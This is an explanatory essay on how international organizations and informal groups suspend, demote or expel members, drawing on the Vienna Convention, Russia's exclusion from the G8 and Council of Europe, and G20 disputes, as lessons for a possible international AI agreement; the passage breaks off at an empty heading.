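# Suspension, Demotion and Withdrawal Rules in International Clubs, and What They Could Do for an AI Agreement

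## What a club can do to a member that breaks its rules

When a member of an international organization or informal group of states breaks its commitments, what the others can do depends largely on the rules the founders wrote or failed to write. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, suspended Russia's rights of representation on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and ended its membership on 16 March. Removal took 20 days, counting both dates, which are given in the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022). The European Union cannot expel a member, however serious the breach. In a 2018 ruling on whether a state can take back its notice of withdrawal, the Court of Justice of the EU relied on the principle that nobody can force a member state out of the Union against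 its will.

Both bodies are clubs, meaning groups of states with limited membership whose members get benefits that outsiders do not. An international AI agreement that admitted new members over time would also be a club. It would probably eventually have to deal with defection, which is a member's serious breach of the core obligations, whether hidden or open.

### Suspension, demotion, expulsion and withdrawal

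Suspension is the temporary loss of some or all membership rights while the state remains a member. Demotion is narrower, because the state loses only a particular right, such as a vote, a seat or access to funding. Lawyers often call both suspension, and *With or Without You* (Steininger 2021), a comparison of human rights systems in Europe, the Americas and Africa, defines the term broadly enough to cover both. The distinction matters because a club that lacks the votes to suspend a member outright may still be able to take away one seat.

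Expulsion by the other members is formally distinct from voluntary withdrawal, but the two are harder to separate in practice. A state that expects to be expelled has good reason to leave first, because it can then tell its own public that it chose to go. Greece left the Council of Europe in December 1969, when the Council's ministers were about to act against the Greek military government.

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, political scientists who maintain a dataset of departures from international organizations, explained in a 2026 article for Good Authority that governments use "expulsion" and "suspension" interchangeably, and that only a handful of expulsions have ever been permanent. A scale of severity may be more useful than these two terms. Buscemi, in *Outcasting the Aggressor* (2022), ranked the measures that international organizations took against Russia between February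 and June 2022. Her mildest category is the loss of some participation rights or a partial cut in services. The next categories, in order of severity, are the interruption of services such as loans or technical help, full suspension, and expulsion.

The range of penalties a club can use depends partly on whether it is formal or informal. Political scientists usually reserve the term "international organization" for a body with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Membership of such a body is a legal status, and ending it may require a vote, a formal announcement or a waiting period. Informal groups such as the G7 have no founding treaty, and their membership can change from one summit to the next. Their members can therefore act faster because they have no formal procedure to follow, but they also have no agreed rule for settling disagreements about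 whether a country is still a member.

### What the law of treaties provides by default

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, a treaty about how states make, interpret and end treaties, supplies default rules where a founding treaty leaves gaps. Negotiators can nearly always write stricter or looser rules into their own agreement, so the defaults matter most when an agreement has no rules of its own. Not every state has joined the Convention (the United States signed but never ratified it), but much of it restates customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined.

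Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the state must leave the whole treaty, not just some of its clauses.

Under Article 56, a state cannot leave a treaty that does not mention exit unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. However, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in Good Authority, know of no organization that has refused to let a member go, even where its treaty was silent. Silence on exit seems to give the remaining members a legal argument and perhaps a year's delay.

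Article 60 deals with the response to a breach, and only a "material" breach counts. A state commits one if it repudiates the treaty without a legal ground for doing so, or if it violates a provision that is essential to the treaty's object or purpose. For a treaty with more than two parties, the Article then gives different powers to different states:

- The other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it. They may do this toward the defaulting state alone or among all the parties.
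- A party that the breach specially affects may, on its own, suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any party other than the defaulter may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if the treaty is one where a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every party. An arms limitation treaty, in which each state holds back because the others do, seems to fit that description.

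Only unanimous agreement among the other members can end the defaulting state's participation. A state acting alone can only suspend. The defaulter has no vote, but any one of its friends can block the decision. Unanimity is also harder to reach in a larger club. If each of the other members had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to act, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would agree is about 63 percent in a club of ten and about 8 percent in a club of fifty. Real governments do not decide independently, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

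The procedure is also slow. Under Articles 65 and 66, a party that wants to rely on a breach must notify the others in writing and normally wait at least three months. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, a party can start conciliation. Nothing excludes the accused party from objecting, so by doing so on the last day of a three-month wait, it could delay conciliation until about fifteen months after the notice. Waiting too long to invoke a breach is also risky, because under Article 45 a state can lose the right to do so if it knows of the breach and behaves as though it accepts the situation.

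Suspending a member under a club's charter differs from suspending a treaty under the Vienna Convention. A member suspended under a charter typically loses rights but keeps its duties. When states suspend a treaty, Article 72 of the Convention releases both sides from performing it toward each other during the suspension, though neither may obstruct its resumption. This restores a balance between the parties, but it is an odd penalty because it frees the defaulting state from the obligation it was breaking. That may be tolerable in a trade deal, but in an agreement meant to stop every member from doing something dangerous, it could be close to what the defector wanted.

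Article 70 sets out what happens to rights and duties when a treaty ends, and the same rules apply when a single state withdraws. The state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but it must perform in full throughout the notice period, the time between the announcement and the exit. Withdrawal doesn't affect rights, obligations and legal situations that the treaty's operation had already created, so the state still owes any money it owed before it left. Under Article 43, it also keeps any duties it has under international law independently of the treaty, such as those of customary law.

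### Organizations without an expulsion clause

In *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Mańko (2023) reports that some experts would use Article 60 to suspend or expel a member from an organization whose charter has no clause for it. There are several reasons to think that this works badly, so the missing clause probably still matters.

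An organization has only the powers its members gave it. Buscemi argues that a charter allowing full suspension can plausibly be read to include the smaller power to suspend only some rights. If the charter doesn't mention suspension, there is little basis for inferring that power. Article 60 requires unanimity and a material breach of the organization's own founding treaty. Invading a neighbor plainly breaches the United Nations Charter, but it is much harder to tell whether it breaches the rules of a conference of postal authorities. Some of the bodies that acted against Russia in 2022 had to answer that kind of question.

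Another possible basis is the law of countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured party may commit to make a wrongdoer stop. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, set strict limits on them in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations. An organization may take countermeasures against its own member only if they are consistent with its rules and there is no other appropriate way to make the member comply. If the member has breached those rules, the rules must also provide for countermeasures. The point remains unsettled. Some scholars reject so strict a reading, and Buscemi leans toward applying general international law when a charter is silent.

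Dzehtsiarou and Coffey (2019) argue in *Suspension and Expulsion of Members of the Council of Europe* that an expulsion also has far more legitimacy when the organization's charter provides for it, though they accept that organizations have sometimes relied on unwritten powers. Their example is the Organization of American States, whose original charter had no expulsion clause. When its members excluded Cuba's government in 1962, they had to declare that Cuba had placed itself outside the inter-American system, and not all of them accepted this reasoning.

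A club can still act when its rules have no specific provision for it. Five of the thirteen organizations that Buscemi lists as having moved against Russia in 2022 had no such provision for what they did. She also thinks courts are unlikely to rule on such measures, because political organs control the process and the member has no formal way to appeal. But a missing provision makes action harder, because the members who want to act have to win an argument about whether they may respond at all, as well as one about what the state did. A member that would rather not take sides on what the state did can object to the lack of a provision instead.

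Expulsion is the strongest penalty, but most international organizations have no power to impose it, as Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of the law of international organizations, noted in *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022).

### What the measures are for

Membership sanctions can serve three purposes: to change the offending member's conduct, to deter other members from breaking the rules, and to protect the club's own work. Steininger lists nearly the same purposes, but with "punish" instead of changing conduct. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey treat compliance as the main aim and the organization's legitimacy as the second.

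Expulsion can serve a purpose even if it doesn't change the expelled member's behavior. The jurist Wilfred Jenks, writing in 1935, explained the expulsion clause in the Covenant of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, as a defense against obstruction. Most League business needed unanimity, so a state in breach could have blocked it by voting against everything. Expelling that state would remove its veto even if it kept breaking the rules. The League used the clause once, against the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland. By then, on Steininger's account, the League had lost the strength that effective economic or military sanctions required, and Argentina proposed expulsion as a symbolic gesture to safeguard the League's heritage. Probably no one expected it to stop the invasion.

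Many scholars oppose expulsion because it cuts the ties through which a club might still influence the member. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey think this objection is strong for global organizations devoted to peace, which need everyone to take part, and weaker for a regional body built on shared values, which loses credibility by keeping a member that flouts them. The effect on the organization's reputation is also uncertain. *Suspending Russia from the OSCE*, a comment from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, points out that expulsion may show that an organization stands by its principles, or it may look like an admission that it failed to influence the member.

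Sanctions can also damage the work they are supposed to protect, because a long fight over punishing one member takes time from other business and leaves both sides resentful. Buscemi (2025) writes in *Membership sanctions* that organizations use them cautiously, partly because they could polarize the whole membership, and usually against members that have blatantly put themselves outside the institution's order.

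### Four questions to put to every case

Whether a club can suspend or expel a member depends partly on the size of the majority required, whether the accused state votes, and who can block the decision. The Arab League's charter requires unanimity but excludes the state concerned from the vote. In the United Nations, the General Assembly can suspend or expel a member only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. A small procedural ruling can decide the outcome. In 1939 the League of Nations reached unanimity against the Soviet Union only because the presiding officer ruled that four abstentions did not count. *The Limits of Expulsion*, a study of Russia's place in bodies as different as the World Trade Organization and the G20, also treats procedural feasibility as one factor in whether an expulsion goes ahead. Few organizations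 suspend or expel members automatically, so a government usually has to be willing to start the process.

Losing a formal right may matter little to a state. A club can also withhold practical benefits, and the effect depends on the state's outside option, meaning what it can get elsewhere. Losing a development bank loan matters to a government that no one else will lend to, but is only an inconvenience for one with rich allies willing to lend. Henry Schermers and Niels Blokker write in their standard textbook on international institutions that organizations cannot effectively impose many sanctions on members that neither depend on them nor think them indispensable.

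Surviving obligations are the debts and liabilities from a state's time as a member that continue after it leaves. Jenks thought that certain duties of League members would bind even an expelled state. But *Prospects for Russia's Exclusion from International Structures* (2022), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, warned that Russia might treat the loss of membership as an exemption from some of its international obligations. That risk is a reason to write the surviving duties into the treaty while relations among members are still good.

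A suspended state gets its rights back when the club lifts the suspension, whereas an expelled state has to go through admission again. Returning is easier for a state that has announced its own withdrawal, because Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets it revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect. For suspensions, Steininger describes a best case in which the club names the offending conduct, states what has to change and sets a timetable. According to Good Authority, some clubs have readmitted countries that had not fully met such conditions.

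## Russia's suspension from the G8 and the failed attempts to remove it from the G20

Russia joined the G7 in stages during the 1990s, with no written rule for how it might leave. The group began in 1975, when the leaders of six industrial democracies met in France, and Canada joined a year later. In 1991 the seven met Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet president, alongside their London summit. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, took part in their political discussions from 1994 and attended most of the Denver summit in 1997. By 1998 the group called itself the G8. Although Russia's economy was then smaller than that of any of the seven, US President Bill Clinton wanted it in the group to encourage Yeltsin's reforms and soften his objections to NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe.

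Membership in the G8 gave Russia mostly status and access. Its president spent a few days each year with the leaders of the richest democracies, and in 2006 he hosted them in St. Petersburg. The seat brought no money, and it carried no vote because the group decides by consensus. The finance ministers of the original seven kept meeting without Russia, so the G7 never quite disappeared.

### The decision of March 2014

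Russia held the G8 presidency in 2014 and planned to host the June summit in Sochi. At the end of February its troops took control of Crimea, a part of Ukraine. On 2 March the other seven leaders suspended their preparations for the summit "for the time being" (statement carried by the Kyiv Post). On 12 March they warned that they would take further action, individually and collectively, if Russia annexed Crimea (statement listed by the G7 Research Group, University of Toronto). Russia held a referendum there on 16 March, and President Vladimir Putin signed the annexation treaty on 18 March.

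President Barack Obama called a meeting of the seven leaders in The Hague, where they were due the following week for a nuclear security summit, Eunews reported. They met for about an hour on the evening of 24 March, according to a 2014 article by Vabulas. In *The Hague Declaration* (2014), they announced that they would stay away from Sochi and meet as the G7 in Brussels in June. They also advised their foreign ministers not to attend an April meeting in Moscow and arranged for their energy ministers to meet without Russia.

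The other seven members wrote that they would "suspend our participation in the G-8" until Russia changed course and meaningful discussion was possible again. They never declared Russia itself suspended, which avoided the question of whether they had any power over its membership. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, objected that the G8 was an informal body that gave out no membership cards and could not remove anyone. He may have been right, but it made no difference because the other seven leaders had decided not to attend a summit with Russia.

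Because the G8 had no charter, the other seven members could suspend Russia without a vote, a notice period or a finding that it had broken a particular rule. They could also move the meeting even though Russia held the presidency. But they had to agree with one another. If three or four had gone to Sochi, there would have been two rival summits and a dispute about which was the real one.

The terms for Russia's return were vague. Vabulas noted that the leaders set no timetable and did not speak of expulsion, and that diplomats said they wanted to keep Russia's return possible. A British official said Russia would have to change course to return, but nobody specified whether that meant giving up Crimea or something less. The suspension also left Russia with no duties to the group, because G8 commitments had never been legally binding.

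The other seven members met in Brussels on 4 and 5 June 2014 and have met without Russia ever since. In 2017 the Russian government announced that it had left the G8 permanently. A year later Putin said that Russia had never left, that the others had refused to come, and that he would be glad to see them in Moscow. The G8 had no membership roll, so neither account can be disproved.

Donald Trump called for Russia's return to the group before the 2018 summit in Canada and again in 2019. In 2020 he proposed inviting Putin to the summit he was due to host, but the British and Canadian governments opposed this. In 2025 he called the exclusion a mistake, and the 28-point peace plan that his government put to Ukraine that November included an invitation for Russia to rejoin the G8. Russia was still excluded when the leaders met in France in June 2026. Readmitting it seems to require the agreement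 of all seven governments, as removing it did, so even the most powerful of them has not managed it alone.

### Whether the suspension cost Russia anything

Russia's economy did badly in 2014, but the loss of its G8 seat is an unlikely cause. In March the US and the EU froze the assets of Russian officials and businessmen and barred them from entry. In July, after a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, they restricted Russian state banks' access to Western capital and cut off some oil technology. By the end of December the price of oil had roughly halved. Any of these could hurt companies or the government's budget, whereas losing the G8 seat took away no loans or market access. The seven other leaders treated sanctions as a separate response, in their own paragraph of the declaration, and could have imposed all of them with Russia still in the group.

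That leaves prestige and influence, which are much harder to measure. Other bodies also acted against Russia that spring. In April, for example, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights. Vabulas warned that a suspension's effect is difficult to isolate when it coincides with sanctions, embargoes and cuts in aid. She hoped that daily financial data might one day separate some of that effect from the others.

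She still thought the suspension might affect Russia's conduct, partly because the seven had acted together, and collective sanctions tend to work better than those of a single state. It could also matter to Russia's reputation, since G8 membership had marked the country as part of the top club of democracies. She suspected that Russia's leaders were angrier than they let on, and quoted Michael McFaul, who had just left his post as US ambassador in Moscow, saying that "symbols do matter". A suspension can also prompt others to act. When the Commonwealth, an association made up mostly of former British territories, suspended Zimbabwe in 2002, it had little leverage itself, but commentators expected the suspension to make it harder for Zimbabwe to deal with international lenders.

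Lavrov said at the time that Russia was not clinging to the format and saw no great tragedy if the G8 did not meet. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some people without that interest also thought the suspension was largely symbolic. Vabulas acknowledged that it might have been the toughest measure the governments could agree on. The White House did not describe it as leverage. Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, said in Time's *World Leaders Cancel G-8 Summit in Russia After Ukraine Crisis* that the seven had no need to engage with Russia while it was flagrantly violating international law.

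Vabulas proposed two ways of judging whether the suspension succeeded: Russia might make concessions on Crimea, or it might at least be deterred from moving into eastern Ukraine. Instead, Russia kept Crimea, backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine within weeks, and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It's possible that Russia would have gone further or faster had it remained a member, but nothing in the record supports this. Trump has argued that the war might not have happened if Russia had stayed in the G8, which is also hard to believe, since Russia was a full member when it invaded Georgia in 2008 and held the group's presidency when it annexed Crimea.

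The suspension helped the other seven members more than it hurt Russia. Russia's absence let them use the group to coordinate policy against it. In 2022 they agreed to cap the price of Russian oil, and in 2024 they agreed on a loan to Ukraine backed by the income from frozen Russian assets. Of the three purposes of membership sanctions, protecting the club's own work has the best evidence in this case. The 2025 peace plan suggests that the seat may still have some value as a bargaining chip, although it shows what American negotiators thought Russia would want rather than what Russia would give up for it.

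### Why the same approach failed in the G20

The G20 is as informal as the G8 was. Finance ministers set it up in 1999, and its leaders have met since the financial crisis of 2008. It has no charter, no permanent secretariat and no rule on removing a member. Excluding Russia has nonetheless proved harder than it was in the G8.

Australia was to host the G20 summit in Brisbane in November 2014, and its foreign minister, Julie Bishop, warned in March that Russia might not be welcome. On the day of The Hague meeting, the foreign ministers of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) responded from the same city with a statement that custody of the G20 belongs to all its members equally and that no single member can determine its character. By October the Australian prime minister, Tony Abbott, was threatening to confront Putin in person over the airliner shot down in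 July, which had carried 38 Australian citizens and residents. But he acknowledged that the G20 worked by consensus and that Australia had no right to decide which members came. Putin attended the summit but left early.

The dispute returned after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. On 24 March President Joe Biden said that Russia should be out of the G20, but that the decision depended on the group. If Indonesia, that year's host, and others disagreed, he wanted Ukraine to be able to attend as well. The Chinese foreign ministry had already said that Russia was an important member and that no member had the right to expel another. The Indonesian president, Joko Widodo, kept Russia's invitation and invited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as a guest. In April several Western ministers walked out of a G20 finance meeting when the Russian delegate spoke. Lavrov still attended the leaders'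 summit in Bali that November in Putin's place. Zelensky spoke by video, and the final declaration recorded that most members strongly condemned the war.

The outcomes differed mostly because of how many members opposed Russia in each club. All seven other G8 members wanted to meet without Russia. In the G20, ten of the twenty members (the EU and nine countries) had imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, and nine others had not. If the sanctioning members had left to form their own group, it would have been much like the G7 with a few additions, while China, India and Brazil would have stayed in the G20. Western governments could not have left Russia behind without also leaving those countries, and the purpose of the G20 was to include them.

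A club that plans to grow therefore has to consider that excluding a member may become harder, both because more governments must agree and because each new member has allies and trading partners in the club who may not want to meet without it.

### How the United States kept South Africa out in 2026

The United States was able to exclude South Africa from the G20 on its own in 2026 because it was the host. In November 2025 Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited during the US presidency of the G20. He had boycotted the Johannesburg summit that month, claiming that the South African government persecutes white Afrikaners, which it denies. He also complained that South Africa had refused to hand over the G20 presidency properly.

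Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025), in *America Welcomes a New G20*, gave further reasons for excluding South Africa: its domestic policies, its relations with Iran, its habit of overriding US objections in negotiations, and an economy no longer among the 20 largest. None of these broke a G20 rule, and no G20 rule ties membership to economic rank. Argentina, which is also outside the top 20, kept its place. Rubio wrote that South Africa could have a seat again once it had fixed its "broken system", which left the United States alone to judge whether it had. But the ban covered only the US presidency of the G20, so it would lapse after a year whatever South Africa did.

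South Africa replied in the South African Presidency's *President Ramaphosa notes US statement on South Africa’s G20 participation* (2025) that it belonged to the G20 "in its own name and right" and that its membership depended on all the other members. It added that it had handed the G20 presidency to a US embassy official because no one more senior had come. In ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026), Anil Sooklal, its envoy in New Delhi, repeated the BRICS ministers' argument that no one country may change the group's makeup on its own.

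Other members agreed with South Africa but kept attending. Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026) reports that the head of the African Union's Commission condemned the exclusion in April, yet the Union's negotiator met her American counterpart in October to discuss the draft summit declaration. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly urged Trump to invite South Africa, according to Anews' *Friedrich Merz calls on Trump to invite South Africa to G20 summit* (2026), and in the same speech thanked him for inviting Spain, the Netherlands and Poland. South Africa stepped back from G20 activities in January 2026, so no government had to decide whether to stay away in solidarity. A presidential spokesman had already told TimesLIVE (2025) in December 2025 that the country would wait for the British presidency of 2027.

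Even during its year as host, the US could give Poland a seat at G20 meetings but could not make it a member, though Rubio wrote of Poland's "rightful place" in the group. Poland's minister came as a guest when the foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October. Arab News' *G20 foreign ministers to end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* reported that Russia opposed Polish membership and that diplomats also listed the exclusion of South Africa among the disagreements. Rubio cancelled the group photograph because European ministers would not pose with Lavrov, and the meeting ended with a chairman's statement instead of a joint one.

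South Africa had still not been invited shortly before the leaders' summit, which Trump is to host near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. It had also missed the year's earlier meetings, whereas Russia took part in at least two of them, according to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). Putin has been invited to the summit, but Trump said on 4 December that he did not expect him to come and believed that "a top person" would represent Russia, according to Inquisitr's *Trump expects Putin to skip Miami G20 despite White House invitation* (2026). The host thus excluded a member with which it had a bilateral quarrel while inviting one that had invaded its neighbor. A club that lets its chair decide whom to exclude can expect results like this, because nothing ties the penalty to the seriousness of the breach.

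South Africa's ambassador in Washington said in Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) that talks about 2027 had begun with the British government, the next host. Britain may use its own turn as host against Russia. Hosts traditionally invite every member, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered "No" when The Economist asked whether Putin would be invited, according to Reuters' *Putin will not be invited to Britain’s G20 summit* (2026). According to Hornung's UPI report *Burnham* (2026), Burnham accepted that the G20 draws up the guest list, but said that British sanctions would stop Putin from entering the country. On that reasoning, a host can keep a leader away by controlling its own border, without claiming any power over membership.

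## Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe

Unlike the G8 and the G20, the Council of Europe has a founding treaty with a written procedure for removing a member. If a state is a member, anyone who believes it has violated the European Convention on Human Rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying that state's own courts. Expelling a state therefore takes that court away from the people who live there, and for years this was the main argument for keeping Russia in.

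### Two bodies with separate powers

Article 3 of the Council's Statute, its 1949 founding treaty, requires every member to accept the rule of law and human rights and to cooperate sincerely in the Council's work. If a member has "seriously violated" Article 3, Article 8 allows the Committee of Ministers, where each government has one seat, to suspend the member's rights of representation and ask it to withdraw. If the member refuses, the Committee may end its membership from a date the Committee chooses.

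A member can also leave on its own under Article 7 of the Council of Europe's Statute. Notice given in the first nine months of a financial year takes effect at the end of that year, and later notice takes effect at the end of the next, so the notice period ranges from three to fifteen months.

Article 8 doesn't specify the majority required, and nothing in the Statute stops the accused state from voting. In the 1960s, when the Committee was considering suspending Greece, governments argued over whether they needed unanimity, which would have given Greece a veto. They settled on two-thirds by analogy with the rule for admitting new members, as Dzehtsiarou and Coffey recount. Separately, under Article 9, the Committee may suspend the representation of a member that doesn't pay its dues.

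The Parliamentary Assembly is made up of delegations from the national parliaments. Every year it checks each delegation's credentials, the documents that show who may represent a state. It can refuse them, and until 2019 it could also accept them but take away the delegation's vote. A state demoted in this way kept its seat in the Committee of Ministers and its judge on the Court. The Assembly can act even when governments are unwilling to, and as a result it and the Committee treated Russia differently for five years.

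### From admission to boycott

Russia joined the Council on 28 February 1996, during its first war in Chechnya, and many people thought it was not ready. David Atkinson, a British member of the Assembly, argued for admission partly by saying that the Council could suspend Russia if it failed to meet its obligations. A year earlier he had complained that the Council was admitting countries that fell short of its standards and tolerating it when they broke their promises afterward.

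The Assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2000 over the second Chechen war. It restored them in 2001 because it thought Russia was willing to work toward a solution that met the Council's standards. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey describe a similar episode with Turkey, whose foreign minister began to engage with the Council after the Turkish delegation lost its voting rights in 1981. Both governments cared enough about their standing in the Assembly to talk.

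After Russia annexed Crimea, the same penalty had the opposite effect. The Assembly withdrew the Russian delegation's vote and some other rights in April 2014 and again in 2015, while the Committee of Ministers did not use Article 8. Russia then stopped taking part in the Assembly. It submitted no credentials for 2016, 2017 or 2018, or in January 2019, which spared it the embarrassment of having them refused.

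Russia also began to withhold its contribution, which was about €33 million a year, or about 7 percent of the Council's 2018 budget of €466 million. It kept back two-thirds in 2017 and refused the first installment of €11 million in 2018. Over the two years, it withheld roughly €55 million. Turkey worsened the shortfall by giving up its status as a major contributor in 2017, after criticism of its human rights record, and the Council reported a cumulative financial risk of €42.65 million, the first in its history.

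The Russian government justified its refusal to pay by citing its delegation's absence from the Assembly. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey object that the absence was largely Russia's own doing, since its members could have returned without voting rights. In principle, the Committee could have suspended Russia's representation for non-payment under Article 9, but that would have excluded Russia from the one political body it still attended.

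### The return in 2019

In May 2019 the member states' foreign ministers, meeting in Helsinki, declared that every member should be able to take part in both bodies on an equal footing. The following month the Assembly voted 118 to 62 to change its rules, so that a challenge to a delegation's credentials could no longer take away its right to vote or speak. The Russian delegation returned with full rights, the Ukrainian delegation walked out in protest, and Russia resumed its payments. Russia had not given up Crimea or met the other demands the Assembly had made in 2015.

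To avoid another disagreement over a member's standing, the Assembly and the Committee agreed in early 2020 on a joint procedure for future serious violations. The Assembly, the Committee or the Secretary General can start it. It begins with talks and a plan of steps for the member to carry out, and can end with action under Article 8. The procedure also made it much harder for the Assembly to use its quickest penalty, taking away a delegation's vote, because this now depended on a process that involved the governments too.

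Thorbjørn Jagland, then Secretary General, said that a Russian departure would be "very, very bad" because the Convention and the Court had mattered so much to Russian citizens. The Court had done some good there. Vadim Prokhorov, a lawyer who has represented Russian opposition politicians, told Meduza (*Europe's human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints*, 2026) that in the early 2000s Russia took steps in response to the Court's main rulings, such as *Kalashnikov v. Russia*, on conditions in pretrial detention. By the later Putin years, he said, Russia still paid compensation but ignored everything else.

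Critics of Russia's return thought that restoring its rights before it complied would teach members that withholding money works. The sequence of events supports them, since Russia stopped paying, the rules changed in its favor, and it started paying again. The Council also had non-financial reasons, including the Court, so it is hard to know how much the arrears mattered. But another large contributor facing penalties could easily conclude that withholding money works.

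Dzehtsiarou and Coffey had proposed a way to weigh these arguments a few months earlier. They ask whether keeping a member does more damage to the Council's legitimacy, effectiveness and reputation than expelling it would, and whether the loss of protection for individuals is a good enough reason to keep it. Three considerations go into the comparison of damage:

- **Reputation.** Expulsion hurts the Council's reputation, but keeping a state that only pretends to cooperate can hurt it more.
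- **Other departures.** They think a chain of exits is unlikely unless many members are already unhappy or the departing state dominates the organization. They worry more that, after losing one member, an organization will go easy on the next. South Africa left the International Labour Organization under threat of expulsion, and the organization then largely ignored Portugal's conduct in its African territories.
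- **Money.** Russia paid about 11 percent of the Council's ordinary budget but accounted for 12.2 percent of the Court's pending cases in 2017, so its departure might save about as much as it cost.

The money comparison was too optimistic, because pending cases remain after a state leaves. After 2022 the Court still had thousands of Russian cases to deal with, but no Russian contribution to help pay for them.

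On individual protection, Dzehtsiarou and Coffey point out that the Committee of Ministers, which checks whether states carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, had closed only 743 of 2,492 Russian cases. In 2014 the Court ordered Russia to pay almost €2 billion to the shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up. The Russian parliament then let the country's Constitutional Court declare the European Court's judgments impossible to carry out, and in 2017 it did so with the Yukos award. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey accept that the European Court still helped people in cases the government did not care about, but they conclude that this cannot justify membership forever if the Council has no influence over how the state is run.

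Governments had the same disagreement over Greece, when some wanted to expel the military regime and others feared losing all influence over it. Greece ended the disagreement by leaving, and rejoined in 1974 after the regime fell. This is weak evidence for expulsion, since the regime fell mainly because of its disastrous intervention in Cyprus.

Events after 2019 weakened the claim that Russia was easier to influence from inside the Council. In 2020 Russia amended its constitution to take precedence over the decisions of international bodies. In 2021 it jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and refused an order from the Court to release him. In 2022 it invaded Ukraine. The argument about access to the Court holds up better, because people in Russia could keep bringing complaints for about three more years and thousands of them eventually obtained judgments, though this doesn't show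 how much those judgments were worth.

### The twenty days in 2022

The Committee had never used Article 8 before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It now took these steps:

- **24 February.** On the day the invasion began, the Committee urged Russia to stop it immediately and unconditionally.
- **25 February.** After an exchange of views with the Assembly, the Committee started the Article 8 procedure and suspended Russia's rights of representation with immediate effect. Armenia joined Russia in voting against, and Turkey abstained. As EU Reporter's *Council of Europe suspends Russia’s rights of representation* (2022) explained, Russia remained a member and a party to the Convention, and its judge stayed on the Court.
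- **2 March.** The Committee set out the legal and financial consequences of the suspension and notified Russia.
- **10 March.** The Committee decided to ask the Assembly's opinion on going further.
- **15 March.** The Assembly unanimously concluded that Russia could no longer be a member. It wanted the Committee to request Russia's immediate withdrawal and, if Russia refused, to end its membership as soon as possible. The same day, the Russian government gave notice that it was withdrawing and said that it intended to leave the Convention too.
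- **16 March.** At an extraordinary meeting that morning, the Committee ended Russia's membership from that day.

Russia had already said it was leaving, but its withdrawal under Article 7 would not have taken effect until 31 December. Waiting until then would have kept Russia as a suspended member for nine and a half months and let it present the exit as its own choice. Konstantinos Magliveras noted in Völkerrechtsblog that Russia's foreign ministry was already claiming that EU and NATO countries had turned the Council into an "anti-Russia policy tool". By acting the day after Russia's announcement, the Committee could record in its resolution that Russia's membership had ended under the procedure for serious violations.

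Magliveras thinks the Committee departed from the text of Article 8 because it never asked Russia to withdraw before ending its membership. A request would arguably have been pointless once Russia had announced its departure, though the Statute has no rule on whether the Committee may expel a state that has already given notice. He also objects that the accused state has no right to reply and that no court can review the decision. These objections had no practical effect because nearly every other government wanted Russia out, but they could matter more in a dispute where the facts are less clear than in an invasion.

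The Committee did not use the 2020 joint procedure, which was meant to persuade a member to change over time. Negotiating a plan of reforms would have made little sense while Russian troops were advancing on Kyiv.

### What Russia still owed

The Convention continued to bind Russia for six months after its expulsion, until 16 September 2022. The Court can still judge anything Russia did up to that date, no matter when the case reaches it. This follows the general rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention that leaving a treaty does not cancel obligations that arose under it, and the treaty of the International Criminal Court has a similar rule. Expulsion may have shortened the time people were protected. If the Committee had waited for Russia's withdrawal to take effect, the Convention would probably have bound Russia at least until the end of 2022, unless Russia had formally left the Convention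 sooner.

The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3 on legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022) sets out the other consequences. Russia lost its place in the Committee, the Assembly and several specialized bodies, including the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law. It kept its obligations under Council treaties that are open to non-members. It also owed its arrears and about a fifth of its 2022 dues, for the part of the year before its expulsion.

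The resolution requires Russia to carry out the Court's judgments, under the Committee's continuing supervision. Russia may attend the meetings on its own cases to give and receive information, but not vote. The Council thus kept Russia's duties in force after removing its say in decisions, which is roughly what a club would want from a rule on obligations that outlast membership.

Russia rejected the arrangement almost at once. According to The Insider, it told the Court on 28 March 2022, in its last official communication, that it would not comply with any judgment issued after 16 March. It has since ignored the Court's requests, filed no objections and paid no compensation to applicants.

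### Judgments that Russia ignores

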